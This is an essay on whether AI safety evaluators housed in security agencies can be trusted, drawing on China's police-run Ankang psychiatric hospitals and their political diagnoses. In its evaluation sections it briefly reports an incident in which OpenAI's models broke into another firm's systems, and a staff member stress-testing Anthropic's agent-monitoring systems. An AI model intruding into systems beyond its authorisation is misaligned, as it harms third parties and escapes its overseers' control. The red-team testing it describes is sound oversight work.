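# AI safety evaluators inside security agencies: what China's Ankang police hospitals and later cases show about their credibility

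## What an evaluator is, and why its employer matters

AI evaluation means testing artificial intelligence models to find out what they can do, how they behave and how well their safeguards work. An evaluator is a person or body that examines something and reports a finding that others rely on. Most public concern falls on frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Their developers, nonprofit research groups and governments all test them. In the United States and Britain, some government testing happens inside intelligence and security agencies or with the help of their staff.

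There is a case for putting AI safety evaluators inside security agencies. The UK government argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that only governments can run tests that bear on national security, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge. It also promised evaluations independent of commercial pressure. But an evaluator who works for a security agency answers to an employer with interests of its own, and often cannot show outsiders the evidence. China's Ankang, psychiatric hospitals run by the police, presented the same difficulty. Their doctors diagnosed political dissidents as mentally ill, and outsiders had to decide how far to trust the diagnoses.

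### What happens in an evaluation

A developer typically gives the evaluator a connection for sending the model questions and reading its answers, often before release (pre-deployment testing). The public version's safeguards can hide an ability that a determined attacker would later uncover. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, Britain's AI Security Institute therefore asks developers for a version that doesn't refuse requests, and for the ability to switch safeguards off and train the model further on particular tasks.

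The evaluator then chooses a harm to test for and works out which abilities it would require. The institute uses several kinds of test. Some are sets of questions that software marks against scoring guides written by experts. Others are hacking exercises in which the model must find a hidden "flag" in a target computer system. Specialists also probe the model by hand, and some studies compare people using the model with people using only ordinary tools such as internet search. To test the safeguards, the evaluator tries to get the model to comply with requests it should refuse. The institute estimates that an automated round takes one to two weeks, including the report, and that the deepest testing can take several weeks.

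An evaluator's findings depend heavily on capability elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from testing bodies in nine countries and the European Union, warns that poor elicitation can leave an evaluator badly wrong about a model. A clumsy prompt makes a capable model look weak, while a model looks stronger than it is if the evaluator tuned the prompts on questions that later appear in the test. Two competent teams can therefore score the same model differently, and a reader who sees only the score cannot tell how hard either team tried.

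At the end, the evaluator reports to the developer, a minister or sometimes the public. The UK government said at the outset that its institute would not designate any system "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions. A clean report means only that the evaluator found no serious danger in certain tests of one version of a model. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, recommend that evaluators reassess a model whenever the developer updates it.

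### Four conditions for believing a finding

To rely on such a report, a reader needs to know whether the evaluator was competent, had enough access, was free to reach an unwelcome result, and was free to publish it. A serious failure on any one of these can make a clean report unreliable, even if the others are met.

Competence covers designing tests, eliciting a model's capabilities and interpreting the results. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to prove it through proficiency tests like those that forensic laboratories take, and they include the ability to recognise when the evidence supports no conclusion. For some risks, evaluators also need secret knowledge about weapons or the methods of hostile states, which is where a security agency has most to offer.

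*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, the evaluator can only put questions to the model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access gives a full view and allows retraining. Shallow access produces false negatives, in which the evaluator misses a dangerous ability. Too little time can also produce false positives, in which the evaluator overstates a danger that a few more runs would have ruled out. Evaluators have often had little time. The British institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

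Evaluators have since gained deeper access in some cases. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how a staff member of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which the company's models had broken into another firm's systems, but they could not query the model involved. For such cases, Kalkar and colleagues propose letting the evaluator return "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a developer gains nothing by withholding material.

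An evaluator's freedom to reach an unwelcome result depends on what happens before anyone writes a report. Pressure at that stage seldom needs to be an order. Drawing on research in forensic science, Kalkar and colleagues point out that bias can unintentionally affect what experts notice, which evidence they pursue and how they present it. An evaluator who knows that the director wants a model cleared may stop testing a day early. Good credentials don't prevent this, and neither does putting evaluators in a separate unit. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for auditors free of commercial and political influence, with disclosed financial ties and a waiting period for anyone moving between auditing and industry.

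Freedom to publish matters because outsiders can't use a correct finding they never see. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information about AI tests rarely lets readers tell whether someone softened or withheld bad results. Legal threats can also keep findings from the public. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists legal protection, along with access to models and institutional legitimacy, among the things that determine who can do consequential assessments. For evaluators who work on a developer's premises, Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose giving the developer a narrow right to redact sensitive details. The evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether the redactions affect the conclusions. This scheme assumes that the party making the redactions does not also pay the evaluator's salary.

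### When the employer has a stake in the answer

An evaluator's host agency is the organisation that employs, funds and directs it. The host sets budgets and decides promotions, and in a security agency it also decides what staff may say in public. It can therefore affect both freedoms.

Medicine has studied this problem for longer than the AI field has, and calls it dual loyalty, a conflict between a professional's duty to the person or public served and duty to the employer. The standard account is Physicians for Human Rights' *Dual Loyalty & Human Rights In Health Professional Practice* (2002), a joint project with the University of Cape Town. It defines dual loyalty as a conflict between a clinician's duties to a patient and obligations, "express or implied, real or perceived", to a third party such as an employer, an insurer or the state. Because these obligations can be implied, a doctor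 can be in conflict without ever having received an instruction. The project grew partly out of South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which had documented how health professionals took part in the abuses of apartheid or kept silent about them.

The conflict can distort what clinicians put in writing. In *A Narrative Review of Dual Loyalty Conflicts in Custodial Settings*, Suh, Robinson and Kaplan (2025) reviewed 63 studies of clinicians in prisons, military and immigration detention, and psychiatric institutions. One of the five patterns they found was false or incomplete documentation. Clinicians had withheld reports of abuse, misdiagnosed self-harm, and altered their assessments of injuries to fit what non-medical staff told them. The review is good evidence of the forms these conflicts take, but it cannot show how common they are because it included only studies that described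 them.

Prison doctors in England and Wales around 1980 show how an employer can influence its professionals without falsifying anything. They worked for the Prison Service, and according to *'From Defensive Paranoia to …Openness to Outside Scrutiny'*, a history of the years 1979 to 1986, full-time doctors depended for their careers on the approval of a service whose main concern was order and security. This gave them a reason to avoid unwelcome conclusions. The Official Secrets Act also limited what they could tell outsiders about their work, including any unwelcome conclusions they did reach. Reformers wanted the National Health Service to take over prison medicine.

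In Israel, prison doctors work directly for the prison service, under the ministry responsible for security. *Hepatitis C in Israeli prisons* describes medical decisions that departed from normal professional standards and matched the employer's financial interests, while the health ministry had no clear authority to dictate prison policy. The usual remedy is to change whom the doctors report to while keeping them where the patients are. *Equivalence of care, confidentiality, and professional independence must underpin the hospital care* calls for clinicians who are independent of the prison hierarchy even when they work inside the prison.

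An AI evaluator has no patient, so its duty is to the people who will rely on its finding, such as the public, other ministries and companies that deploy the model. A security agency may have other aims, such as using the model itself, keeping a newly found weakness for its own operations, or avoiding embarrassment to a government that has praised the developer. Private evaluators have conflicts too, since many work at the invitation or expense of the company under test. A government employer removes that commercial conflict but can replace it with a political or operational one.

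### Legitimate secrecy and the other kind

Security agencies keep secrets, and so do all serious AI evaluators, for good reasons. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), lists three kinds of material to withhold. The first is test data with dangerous content, such as detailed questions and answers about building weapons. The second is working methods for breaking a model's safeguards, which attackers could use if they were published. The third is ordinary test questions, many of which should stay private because developers may train later models on anything public, and the test would then measure memory.

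Under the same guidance, evaluators should publish the purpose of the test, the method, the exact version and settings of the model, the statistical uncertainty, the known limitations and any conflict of interest. If a dataset must stay secret, they should still explain how they built and checked it.

These two lists give a rough way to tell legitimate secrecy from secrecy that hides an evaluator's mistakes. If a team finds a form of words that reliably makes a model explain how to attack a power station, it has good reason to keep those words secret. It has no comparable reason to conceal that it tested an outdated version, ran out of time, or could not repeat the result. Other cases are harder to judge. Even if a team says only that a certain model is good at a certain kind of attack, criminals learn which model to use. The AI Security Institute reports that government testing bodies have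 not yet settled what to share. Outsiders also can't tell from a secrecy stamp whether it covers an attack method or an error.

Secrecy also operates inside organisations. An information silo keeps one group's methods and findings from others in the same profession or government. The British institute has described a mild version, in which named groups have access on a "need-to-know" basis and each major AI company and each pre-release test has its own code name. This protects commercial secrets and dangerous findings. It also leaves fewer colleagues who could notice a mistake, and a stricter silo makes readers more dependent on the few people inside it.

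### What a clean report is worth

Arithmetic can show how much damage an interfering host can do. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of models are dangerous, and that an evaluator detects 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 200 are dangerous. The evaluator catches 160 of these and misses 40. It flags 80 of the 800 safe models and clears 720. That makes 760 clean reports, of which 40 are wrong, so a model with a clean report has about a 5% chance of being dangerous, down from 20% before the test.

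Now let the host agency turn some of the 240 adverse findings into clean reports, choosing them at random.

| Adverse findings that the host turns into clean reports | Dangerous models among the cleared | All clean reports | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 760 | about 5% |
| Half | 120 | 880 | about 14% |
| All | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |

In the last row, every model gets a clean report, so the report gives the reader no information, even though the scientists did exactly the same work as in the first row. A host that chose which cases to convert would do more harm with less effort. If the half it converted were all truly dangerous models, the figure in the middle row would rise from 14% to 18%.

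Weak access has a similar effect. If an honest evaluator detects only 50% of dangerous models, a model with a clean report still has a 12% chance of being dangerous. That is close to the figure for a host that turns half the bad findings into clean reports. Outsiders would find it hard to tell the two situations apart.

It also matters whether the host falsifies reports or only withholds them. If it withholds adverse reports and issues nothing in their place, clean reports remain as reliable as before, and a model that receives one has about a 5% chance of being dangerous. If the host withholds every adverse finding and nothing else, a model that was tested but got no report has a 67% chance of being dangerous (160 out of 240). Outsiders can draw that inference only if they know the test took place.

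A host may also want adverse findings. If it turns half the clean results into adverse ones, the chance that a flagged model is really dangerous falls from 67% to 29%, while the remaining clean reports stay as reliable as before. Readers should therefore discount a finding more heavily when it is the one the host would have preferred.

### Why psychiatry is a useful test

Psychiatric diagnosis, like AI evaluation, rests on expert judgement that laypeople cannot check, which is why the employer matters so much. Most psychiatric diagnoses have no laboratory test to confirm them. A family can see that a relative keeps writing angry letters to officials, but they must trust a specialist to say whether the letters are a symptom.

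Forensic psychiatry, the branch that serves courts and prisons, is the closest match to AI evaluation. *Forensic mental health professionals' perceptions of their dual loyalty conflict* describes a three-way relationship between professional, patient and judicial system, and distinguishes clinicians who treat patients from experts who assess them for a court. An AI evaluator is like the court's expert, because someone other than the subject receives the finding and acts on it. In the Ankang hospitals, the police employed the expert, held the subject and acted on the result.

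## The Ankang hospitals: psychiatrists employed by the police

Long before the Ankang network existed, Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin and a few other places had institutions for offenders whom psychiatrists had found mentally ill. In 1987 the government decided to build a national network of them and put the police in charge. The human rights researcher Robin Munro (2000) described how the network operated in *Judicial Psychiatry in China and Its Political Abuses*. He relied mainly on Chinese legal and psychiatric publications, so the evidence on the network's rules is much better than the evidence on life inside the hospitals.

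The idea for the Ankang hospitals came from a conference on mental health that the ministries of Health, Civil Affairs and Public Security held in Shanghai in October 1986. Officials reported that the rate of mental illness had risen from 7 people per thousand in the 1970s to 10.54. They also partly blamed a shortage of treatment places for a rise in violent crime. In April 1987 the three ministries issued a joint Opinion, a policy document that became the Ankang's legal basis. In it they called for a national mental health law, more forensic assessment, and a network of police-run centres to hold and treat severely mentally ill offenders.

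The police network grew quickly. Sixteen hospitals were operating by May 1988 and twenty by 1992, and Human Rights Watch's *China* (2005) put the number at around 25. The government eventually wanted one for every city of a million people or more, which would have meant over seventy. A large Ankang held about 1,000 people, and the one in Tianjin perhaps twice as many. China did not pass its mental health law until 2012, and the law did not end the practice. *Drugged and Detained*, a 2022 report by the human rights group Safeguard Defenders, found that most victims were by then in ordinary psychiatric wards.

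### Doctors on the police payroll

According to Human Rights Watch, all the staff of the Beijing Ankang, including doctors and nurses, were full-time officers of the city's Public Security Bureau. It does not give their ranks or mention uniforms. The Los Angeles Times' *Chinese Dissident Tells of Abuse in Asylum* describes the doctors and nurses of the whole network as bureau officials. A woman held in the Shanghai institution in 1987, just before it took the Ankang name, distinguished the medical staff from "several police" who came running when an alarm sounded and tied patients to their beds. Her account suggests that the two groups did different work, whatever their formal status.

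These bureaus belong to the Ministry of Public Security, China's police ministry. *Wang Wanxing Speaks Out About China's "Ankang" System* (2006), a report by the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC), confirms that this ministry alone administered the hospitals. English-language accounts often refer loosely to "the security authorities", so readers may confuse the police ministry with the Ministry of State Security, China's separate civilian intelligence service. The Ministry of State Security did not sign the 1987 Opinion or run the Ankang.

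The police had a more direct interest in the diagnoses than an intelligence service would have had, because they had usually made the arrest. A finding that the detainee was mentally ill spared them a trial and supported their view that the person was dangerous. A psychiatrist who found no illness and saw no reason for custody would have embarrassed their own employer.

### From arrest to release

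A political case began with an arrest. The usual charge was counterrevolution until 1997 and endangering state security after that. Most of the people the police then sent to psychiatrists had made speeches, shouted slogans, handed out leaflets or put up posters.

The 1995 police law allowed officers to send a person with suspected mental illness who "seriously endangers public security" to a designated institution, such as an Ankang or the locked ward of an ordinary hospital. They needed approval from a police office at county level or above and had to tell the person's guardian, but the law did not require a psychiatric assessment before or afterwards. Meng Xiaoxia, a shoe-factory worker in Xi'an, had protested when her employer failed to discipline a colleague who had beaten her unconscious. She told the German weekly *Die Zeit* that a local police chief declared her mentally ill and that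 she spent ten years in the city's Ankang without a psychiatric examination.

In more formal cases the police, the prosecutors or a court referred the detainee for assessment. Under national rules from 1989, only they could do so. Referral put the detainee at an immediate disadvantage, because time spent under assessment did not count towards the legal limits on detention before trial.

The same rules set up assessment committees in each province and major city, with officials and experts from the courts, prosecutors, police, justice and health departments. The committee appointed at least two assessors for each case. They had to decide whether the person was mentally ill at the time of the alleged offence and, if so, whether he or she was legally responsible for it. They could not ask whether the act should have been a crime, or whether the person had committed it.

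In *Political Psychiatry in Post-Mao China and its Origins in the Cultural Revolution*, Munro (2002) concluded that general psychiatrists working part-time for the police probably examined most forensic cases. Much of the work took place in civilian hospitals. The Anding Hospital in Beijing carried out 931 assessments between 1983 and 1987, and the Shanghai Municipal Center for Mental Health carried out 1,034 between 1982 and 1989. The original diagnosis therefore often came from a civilian doctor, although the Ankang doctors who later held the patient were police officers.

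A detainee could ask for a second assessment. Under the 1989 rules, the committee "may, depending upon the circumstances" agree, and a 1996 revision of criminal procedure also let suspects apply for one. But the request went to the authorities that had organised the first assessment, and making one gave the detainee no right to choose an outside doctor.

The assessors' findings did not bind the police or prosecutors, who decided what to do next. If the assessors found a detainee not legally responsible, the police or prosecutors normally suspended the criminal case, so no judge heard it. They could then send the person home under family supervision, to an ordinary hospital or to an Ankang. Shanghai's regulations of 1986, the most detailed that Munro found, gave the police complete authority over committal once the assessors had reported. None of the national rules on assessment provided for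 an appeal against committal.

Committal also had no fixed term. Under a principle of commensurability, an offender who was not legally responsible generally stayed in psychiatric custody for at least as long as the prison sentence would have lasted. Officials ranked political offences among the most serious, so a leaflet could lead to a very long stay. The average stay in the Ankang was about five and a half years, and some inmates stayed for twenty or more. Human Rights Watch reports that inmates had no right to a periodic medical review, and that neither the courts nor any other government agency supervised the hospitals.

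The case of Wang Wanxing, a dissident whom independent psychiatrists examined after his release, shows how little release could depend on medical progress. Police arrested him in June 1992 for a one-man protest in Tiananmen Square, and he spent most of the next thirteen years in the Beijing Ankang. They let him out in 1999 but took him back three months later, after he announced a press conference. On 11 August 2005 the hospital recorded that his delusions had "shown no conspicuous improvement" and recommended continued medication and strict guardianship. Five days later police put him on a flight to Germany, so either the doctors did not believe their own report or someone had overruled them.

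### Who qualified for admission

The fullest version of the admission criteria appears in an official encyclopedia of police work published in 1990. A later Chinese book traces them to a police conference in Tianjin in December 1987. The encyclopedia first names three types of mentally ill people for the police to take into custody:

- "Romantic maniacs" wander the streets, take food from others, expose themselves or look dishevelled.
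- "Political maniacs" shout slogans, write "reactionary" banners and letters, make anti-government speeches, and "express opinions on important domestic and international affairs".
- "Aggressive maniacs" attack people, smash property, or commit murder or arson.

The encyclopedia then gives five working categories. One covers people who carry knives and commit violence, people who are suicidal, and arsonists. Another covers people who expose themselves in busy places, and a third covers those who drift in from other areas and disturb public order. The other two have a political use: they cover people who shout slogans or distribute leaflets with "an undesirable political influence", and people who disrupt the work of Party and government offices. Police often applied the last category to petitioners, people who repeatedly bring complaints about officials to government offices. The encyclopedia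 also ties enforcement to public events rather than symptoms, advising officers to round up the mentally ill more actively around festivals and visits by foreign guests.

Most countries allow compulsory admission of some mentally ill people, chiefly those who pose a physical danger to themselves or others. United Nations principles adopted in 1991 also permit it when a patient with impaired judgement is likely to deteriorate. The Chinese criteria also covered danger to the political order. In 2000 Munro knew of no other country that included "political harm to society" in its definition of psychiatric dangerousness, although a few, notably Cuba, still detained dissidents in hospitals.

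Some psychiatrists treated the two kinds of danger as equivalent. A 1988 study of 222 offenders with schizophrenia counted 66 cases of murder or serious injury, 55 political cases and 48 disturbances of social order. It added the three together to show how serious a threat such patients posed. Another study, led by Li Congpei, one of China's most eminent forensic psychiatrists, discussed people who openly mailed "reactionary letters" under the heading of violent behaviour.

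As written, the criteria applied only to people who were already mentally ill. A sane person who handed out leaflets was supposed to go to prison instead. The safeguard against committing sane people therefore depended entirely on the diagnosis, and it failed if psychiatrists treated the leaflets themselves as evidence of illness.

### Political monomania and litigation mania

Chinese authorities said that Wang suffered from "paranoid psychosis" or "political monomania". Human Rights Watch notes that political monomania appears in no internationally recognised list of psychiatric illnesses. A 1994 textbook by a leading official at the Beijing Ankang divides paranoid psychosis into two forms, "litigious mania" (also translated as "litigation mania") and "political mania". According to the textbook, patients with litigious mania have mainly delusions of persecution, and they complain and petition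 without end. Patients with political mania have delusions about state policies. They study politics avidly, develop their own theories and try to spread them.

The textbook's example is a middle-aged man who resigned from his job to research "modern humanism". He wrote manuscripts tens of thousands of characters long and sent them to newspapers and the Academy of Social Sciences. When nobody would publish them, he asked foreigners to. The man may have been ill, but the summary describes no symptom that would distinguish him from a healthy writer whose work was rejected.

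ChinaFile's *China's Psychiatric Terror* retells a second case from Munro's research, which is more revealing because the assessors recorded evidence against their own conclusion. Zhu, a 57-year-old retired worker and Communist Party member, was a Maoist who opposed Deng Xiaoping's reforms. He set out his objections in a manifesto of 100,000 characters, got hold of a machine to print it, and wrote to the country's leaders. His workmates thought he was orderly and sane, if eccentric. The psychiatrists agreed that his "overall mental activity remained normal" and that his ideas were "not entirely absurd", but still diagnosed him with paranoid psychosis, partly because they thought his views didn't suit a man of his position and education.

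Psychiatrists also treated open protest as a sign of mental illness. Textbooks of the 1980s described some detainees as lacking any instinct for self-preservation because they had signed their real names to political posters and then had not run away. Police expected real enemies of the state to hide, so a dissident who acted openly and admitted everything was more likely to be labeled mentally ill than one who used a false name.

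Once a patient had the label, staff could treat even true statements as symptoms. In 1993 a woman working with a British television team posed as one of Wang's relatives, entered the Beijing Ankang on a visiting day and secretly filmed an interview with him, part of which aired in Britain. Wang later said that when he told the staff about the interview, they dismissed it as further proof of his delusions.

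Some of the political detainees may have been mentally ill. *Dangerous Minds*, Munro's 2002 report for Human Rights Watch and the Geneva Initiative on Psychiatry, takes no position on how many were, because no independent doctor had examined them. Some people had broken down under the political campaigns of earlier decades and expressed their illness in political language. Munro objects that the detainees had committed no recognised crime and posed no physical danger, so even those who were ill belonged in ordinary care.

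Political cases were also a small part of the hospitals' work. The Los Angeles Times' *Groups Condemn Use of Psychiatry as a Political Tool* reports that, according to human rights groups and former prisoners, the vast majority of inmates had genuine disorders and had committed crimes. The Hangzhou Ankang admitted 41 political cases between 1978 and 1989, 7.8% of its total admissions. The share was 17.1% in 1978 and 14.6% in 1989, both years of pro-democracy protest. It is hard to think of a medical reason for political paranoia to peak in those two years. The same doctors may well have diagnosed arsonists competently, so a good record in ordinary cases would not have shown that their political diagnoses were sound.

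Assessment statistics suggest that much of the sorting took place before a psychiatrist saw anyone. At twelve hospitals that reported to a national conference in 1987, assessors found mental illness in 87.5% of cases of all kinds. The rate was similar for political cases at one civilian hospital in Hangzhou, where assessors found mental illness in 87 of 103, or 84%. Liu Xiehe, a reform-minded forensic psychiatrist whom ChinaFile quotes, said assessors presumed illness because they assumed the police would not otherwise have sent the person. The police may have referred mostly people who were visibly unwell. But if assessors relied on that presumption, readers could learn little from their reports beyond the fact that the police had made a referral.

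The total number of political detainees is uncertain. Newspapers, including the Los Angeles Times, have written that Human Rights Watch "documented" 3,000 cases, but Munro extrapolated that figure from the twelve hospitals, which had carried out nearly 8,000 assessments, or about 670 each. He assumed that thirty hospitals did such work, which gives about 20,000 assessments, and that 15% of the cases were political, which gives 3,000. He called this a rough estimate that was probably too low. A survey by Jia Yicheng, China's senior forensic psychiatrist, found that only about 3% of assessments in 1981–86 were political, which would reduce the estimate to 600. Other local studies from the 1980s found 10% to 15%. The estimate also covers every kind of psychiatric custody, not only the Ankang hospitals.

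### The Soviet special hospitals

China modeled its system on the Soviet Union's. In the 1950s, Soviet experts helped China set up forensic psychiatry and brought with them the theory that some political dissent is a symptom of illness. Like China's Ankang hospitals, the Soviet "special psychiatric hospitals" that held dissidents were run by a police ministry, the Interior Ministry. A common diagnosis was "sluggish schizophrenia", a supposed form of schizophrenia that develops slowly. Different studies have confirmed between two and three hundred Soviet cases from the 1970s and 1980s, and unconfirmed estimates run to several thousand.

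In Soviet political cases, the KGB, the security service, usually investigated and the Interior Ministry provided the hospital, while in China the Ministry of Public Security did both. Soviet law required assessors to find a defendant either fully responsible or not responsible at all. Chinese assessors could also choose "limited responsibility", which could shorten a defendant's prison sentence but not set them free.

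No Chinese forensic psychiatrist had described these cases from the inside, so Munro used a Soviet parallel to explain how the doctors might have reasoned. Walter Reich, an American psychiatrist who had interviewed Soviet dissidents and psychiatrists, wrote in 1978 that an assessor often did not know whether the KGB wanted a dissident in hospital. It was safer to assume that it did, and the assessor would then see more symptoms than he otherwise would, without anyone giving an order. He might also have thought a diagnosis was kinder, since a dissident found sane was almost certain to go to prison. That reasoning was shaky in China, because a prison sentence had an end date and hospital confinement did not.

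### What other psychiatrists knew

If the Ankang doctors were under such pressure, one might have expected other Chinese psychiatrists to object. One explanation for their silence is that they did not know what the police hospitals were doing, because separate authorities ran the institutions where they worked. Public Security ran the Ankang, the health authorities oversaw ordinary mental hospitals, and the Ministry of Civil Affairs ran welfare institutes with closed wards for the destitute.

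There is good evidence that forensic psychiatrists were separated from regular psychiatrists. The two groups had different employers and careers. Some of the relevant books were for police readers only. A 1992 manual for police officials is marked "for internal circulation only", and the Shanghai police yearbook that printed the city's committal rules has a similar marking. Human Rights Watch's *The Ankang* adds that a police newspaper listed regulations for running the hospitals and admitting patients, but that no copies of the regulations had been found. Forensic psychiatrists held their own conferences on custody about every two years. Most of the hospitals were closed to outsiders, including Chinese ones. Munro thought that regular psychiatrists probably had little direct knowledge of the forensic field.

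The separation was far from complete, however. The Ministry of Health had signed the 1987 Opinion, so its leaders knew that the police were building psychiatric hospitals. They may not have known how police would treat dissidents, since the admission criteria apparently came eight months later. Health officials also sat on the assessment committees, and civilian hospitals assessed political suspects on their own premises. The general psychiatrists who did this work part-time then returned to colleagues and patients in ordinary wards.

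Psychiatric journals also covered political cases. A January 1999 review in the *Chinese Journal of Psychiatry* gathered 9,925 forensic assessments from 231 articles published in ten journals between 1976 and 1995, and listed 375 of the assessments as "political cases". Three psychiatrists at the Hangzhou Ankang published their study of 41 political patients in a clinical journal in 1996. Soviet psychiatrists never published such figures. According to Munro, however, most of the Chinese works had extremely small print runs and reached only a few libraries.

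In 1987 Jia Yicheng surveyed twelve papers for a national conference and counted 1,621 people assessed for "reactionary or counterrevolutionary" speech or action, 21% of the 7,699 criminal cases. Nearly all dated from 1976 or earlier. In a textbook the following year, he mentioned that Soviet psychiatrists had labelled dissidents as schizophrenic and that foreign colleagues had criticised them for it, but he did not criticise them himself. He did not connect the Soviet abuses to China until 1998, when he described them in the *Shanghai Archives of Psychiatry* and wrote that "similar practices have also occurred in certain parts of China".

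Jia wrote that psychiatrists had "now discovered" this, but he had published the Chinese figures and described the Soviet practice a decade earlier, so a lack of information cannot explain the delay. He named no hospital or doctor in the sentence and did not say whether the practice had ended. Still, the admission shows that a very senior member of the profession recognised the problem and could say so in print, at least briefly and in a specialist journal.

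Other psychiatrists probably stayed silent for several reasons. Some did not know about the abuses, since a clinician treating depression in a provincial hospital had little reason to read forensic journals and no way to visit an Ankang. Munro believes that a relatively small minority of the profession took part.

Others, especially the part-time assessors, read the police file and met the detainee, so they knew that the alleged offence was a poster or a petition, but they did not consider what that implied. Their instructions told them not to question the charge, and their textbooks taught that such behaviour could be a symptom of mental illness. Human Rights Watch found only one brief reference to the Soviet abuses in all the Chinese psychiatric literature it consulted up to 2000, the passage in Jia's textbook. An assessor who had never heard of the Soviet scandal would have had less reason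 to doubt the textbooks.

Still others may have understood but been unable to speak. The police were far more powerful than the doctors' professional society, and a visiting psychiatrist wrote in Psychiatric Times that Chinese psychiatry was a struggling profession with low pay and prestige. Munro suggests that some of those who published figures on political cases were trying to draw attention to the cases, and kept their tone neutral to protect themselves. That is possible, but an author who saw nothing wrong would have published the same figures.

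In August 1976, while Mao was still alive, the psychiatrist Yang Desen published an attack on the official doctrine that mental illness came from incorrect political thinking. He took a serious risk, and the profession later accepted his view. But he was disputing a medical theory in a medical journal, whereas a psychiatrist who objected to the Ankang would have been accusing the police of locking up sane people. The police could also commit someone to a hospital without asking a doctor.

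Sharing information between the ministries would have helped only the psychiatrists who did not know what was happening. The assessors already had access to the files, and needed permission to challenge the charge as well as examine the patient. Anyone who had already reached the unwelcome conclusion needed an employer other than the police, or a colleague abroad who could examine the patient and publish the result.

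## How outsiders tested the Ankang diagnoses

When Munro published his first study in 2000, most outsiders assumed that China, though harsh towards dissidents, had never used psychiatry against them. Hardly any foreigners had been inside an Ankang. A delegation led by the World Health Organization had briefly visited the one in Tianjin in 1987, but no independent doctor had examined a political inmate. Munro instead began with what Chinese psychiatrists and police officers had published for their colleagues.

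### Reading the published figures

In late 1989 Munro came across an article in a Chinese legal textbook about criminal detainees whom psychiatrists had assessed. It listed about 12% of them as "political cases". Munro wondered what a political case could be in psychiatry, and searched journals, legal textbooks and scholarly studies for more. He found dozens of similar percentages, along with case histories and definitions that showed what the detainees had done to get arrested.

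The method's strength is that the authors had no motive to invent political cases, since most worked within the system they were describing. Their figures also follow Chinese politics closely. At Shanghai's main psychiatric centre, political cases made up 72.9% of forensic assessments in 1970–71, at the height of the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against supposed enemies of socialism. At a hospital in another large city, the share was 54% in 1977. By the early 1990s, the share had fallen to between 1% and a few percent nationally. Munro links the last fall to fewer arrests for "counterrevolution", so it doesn't show that doctors had changed how they diagnosed the people the police brought them.

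Published figures could not show whether any particular patient was ill, and the history Munro uncovered gives good reason for caution, because people had been wrongly judged both sane and ill. During the Cultural Revolution, Red Guards dragged mentally ill people out of hospitals, beat them into "confessing" that they were sane, and had them imprisoned or shot as political criminals. In the same years, the police sent sane activists to asylums. Munro thought only qualified outsiders with full access to the hospitals could settle individual cases.

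### The dispute of 2002

In March 2002 the *Journal of the American Academy of Psychiatry and the Law* printed a summary of Munro's findings alongside several responses. Lu and Galli (2002), in *Psychiatric Abuse of Falun Gong Practitioners in China*, called his work the best available guide but warned that state control of information made the true extent of the abuse extremely hard to verify. Others thought Munro was seriously mistaken.

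Alan Stone, a Harvard professor of law and psychiatry and former president of the American Psychiatric Association, attacked Munro's evidence in *Psychiatrists on the Side of the Angels* (2002). He argued that a paper does not become official or authoritative because China's censors let it through, and that Munro had combined studies of quite different groups to produce national rates. He complained that Munro, who was not a psychiatrist, had apparently had no contact with Chinese clinicians or their hospitals. Sing Lee, a psychiatrist who had done fieldwork in China, and Arthur Kleinman, a Harvard psychiatrist and anthropologist, went further in *Psychiatry in its political and professional contexts* (2002). In a sentence Munro quotes, they said he had relied "entirely on indirect accounts and unconfirmed sources". Munro replied that most of his evidence came from China's own professional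 literature, and that their evidence dealt almost entirely with recent Falun Gong cases.

Stone's point about mixed samples seriously weakens the estimate of 3,000 political detainees, which Munro derived from published studies and statistics. It weakens the individual studies much less. Three doctors at the Hangzhou Ankang counted 41 political patients in their own wards, so showing that such patients existed doesn't require combining samples. Lee and Kleinman were right that the evidence was indirect, but a hospital's published count of its own patients can hardly be called unconfirmed.

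The critics and Munro also disagreed about intent. Stone believed that most of the doctors were sincere. He pointed out that the content of delusions comes from the patient's surroundings. American patients think the CIA is after them, and a Washington hospital had a special category of "White House cases". He read the Chinese case histories as reasonable attempts at a difficult diagnosis. Stone had examined Pyotr Grigorenko, a Soviet general whose open defiance of the authorities had led Soviet psychiatrists to find him grandiose and paranoid. Grigorenko told him that if being ready to risk one's life was evidence of mental illness, he was probably a madman.

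The assessors were quite plausibly sincere, but Munro's argument doesn't depend on bad faith, since he objected to the arrests themselves. A sincere misdiagnosis also misleads the people who rely on it as much as a dishonest one does. Stone's American comparison is weaker than it looks, because a man who believes the CIA has wired his teeth has a delusion that happens to involve politics, whereas some Chinese assessors found little wrong with a patient apart from his politics.

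The two sides disagreed less about the wider profession than their tone suggested. Stone called Chinese psychiatrists "more victims than victimizers", and Munro agreed that the great majority had no part in the abuse. But Stone also wrote that nobody had made the case that psychiatrists took an active part in the Cultural Revolution. Munro made that case in the same issue, quoting civilian and military psychiatrists who in 1972 blamed most mental illness on a "bourgeois worldview", and another who claimed in 1977 that political re-education could cure 90% of patients. The Shanghai assessments of 1970–71 are further evidence that forensic work continued while many ordinary hospitals had almost stopped functioning.

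Much of the argument concerned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the government banned in 1999. Police had sent several hundred of its followers to psychiatric hospitals. Stone observed that most had gone to ordinary hospitals without forensic assessment, so their cases were not evidence about the Ankang. Munro had already conceded this. In one case Munro had collected, a hospital refused to admit a woman until the authorities pressured it. A doctor then told her family that she had no mental illness, but that the staff had to medicate her because the police had sent her.

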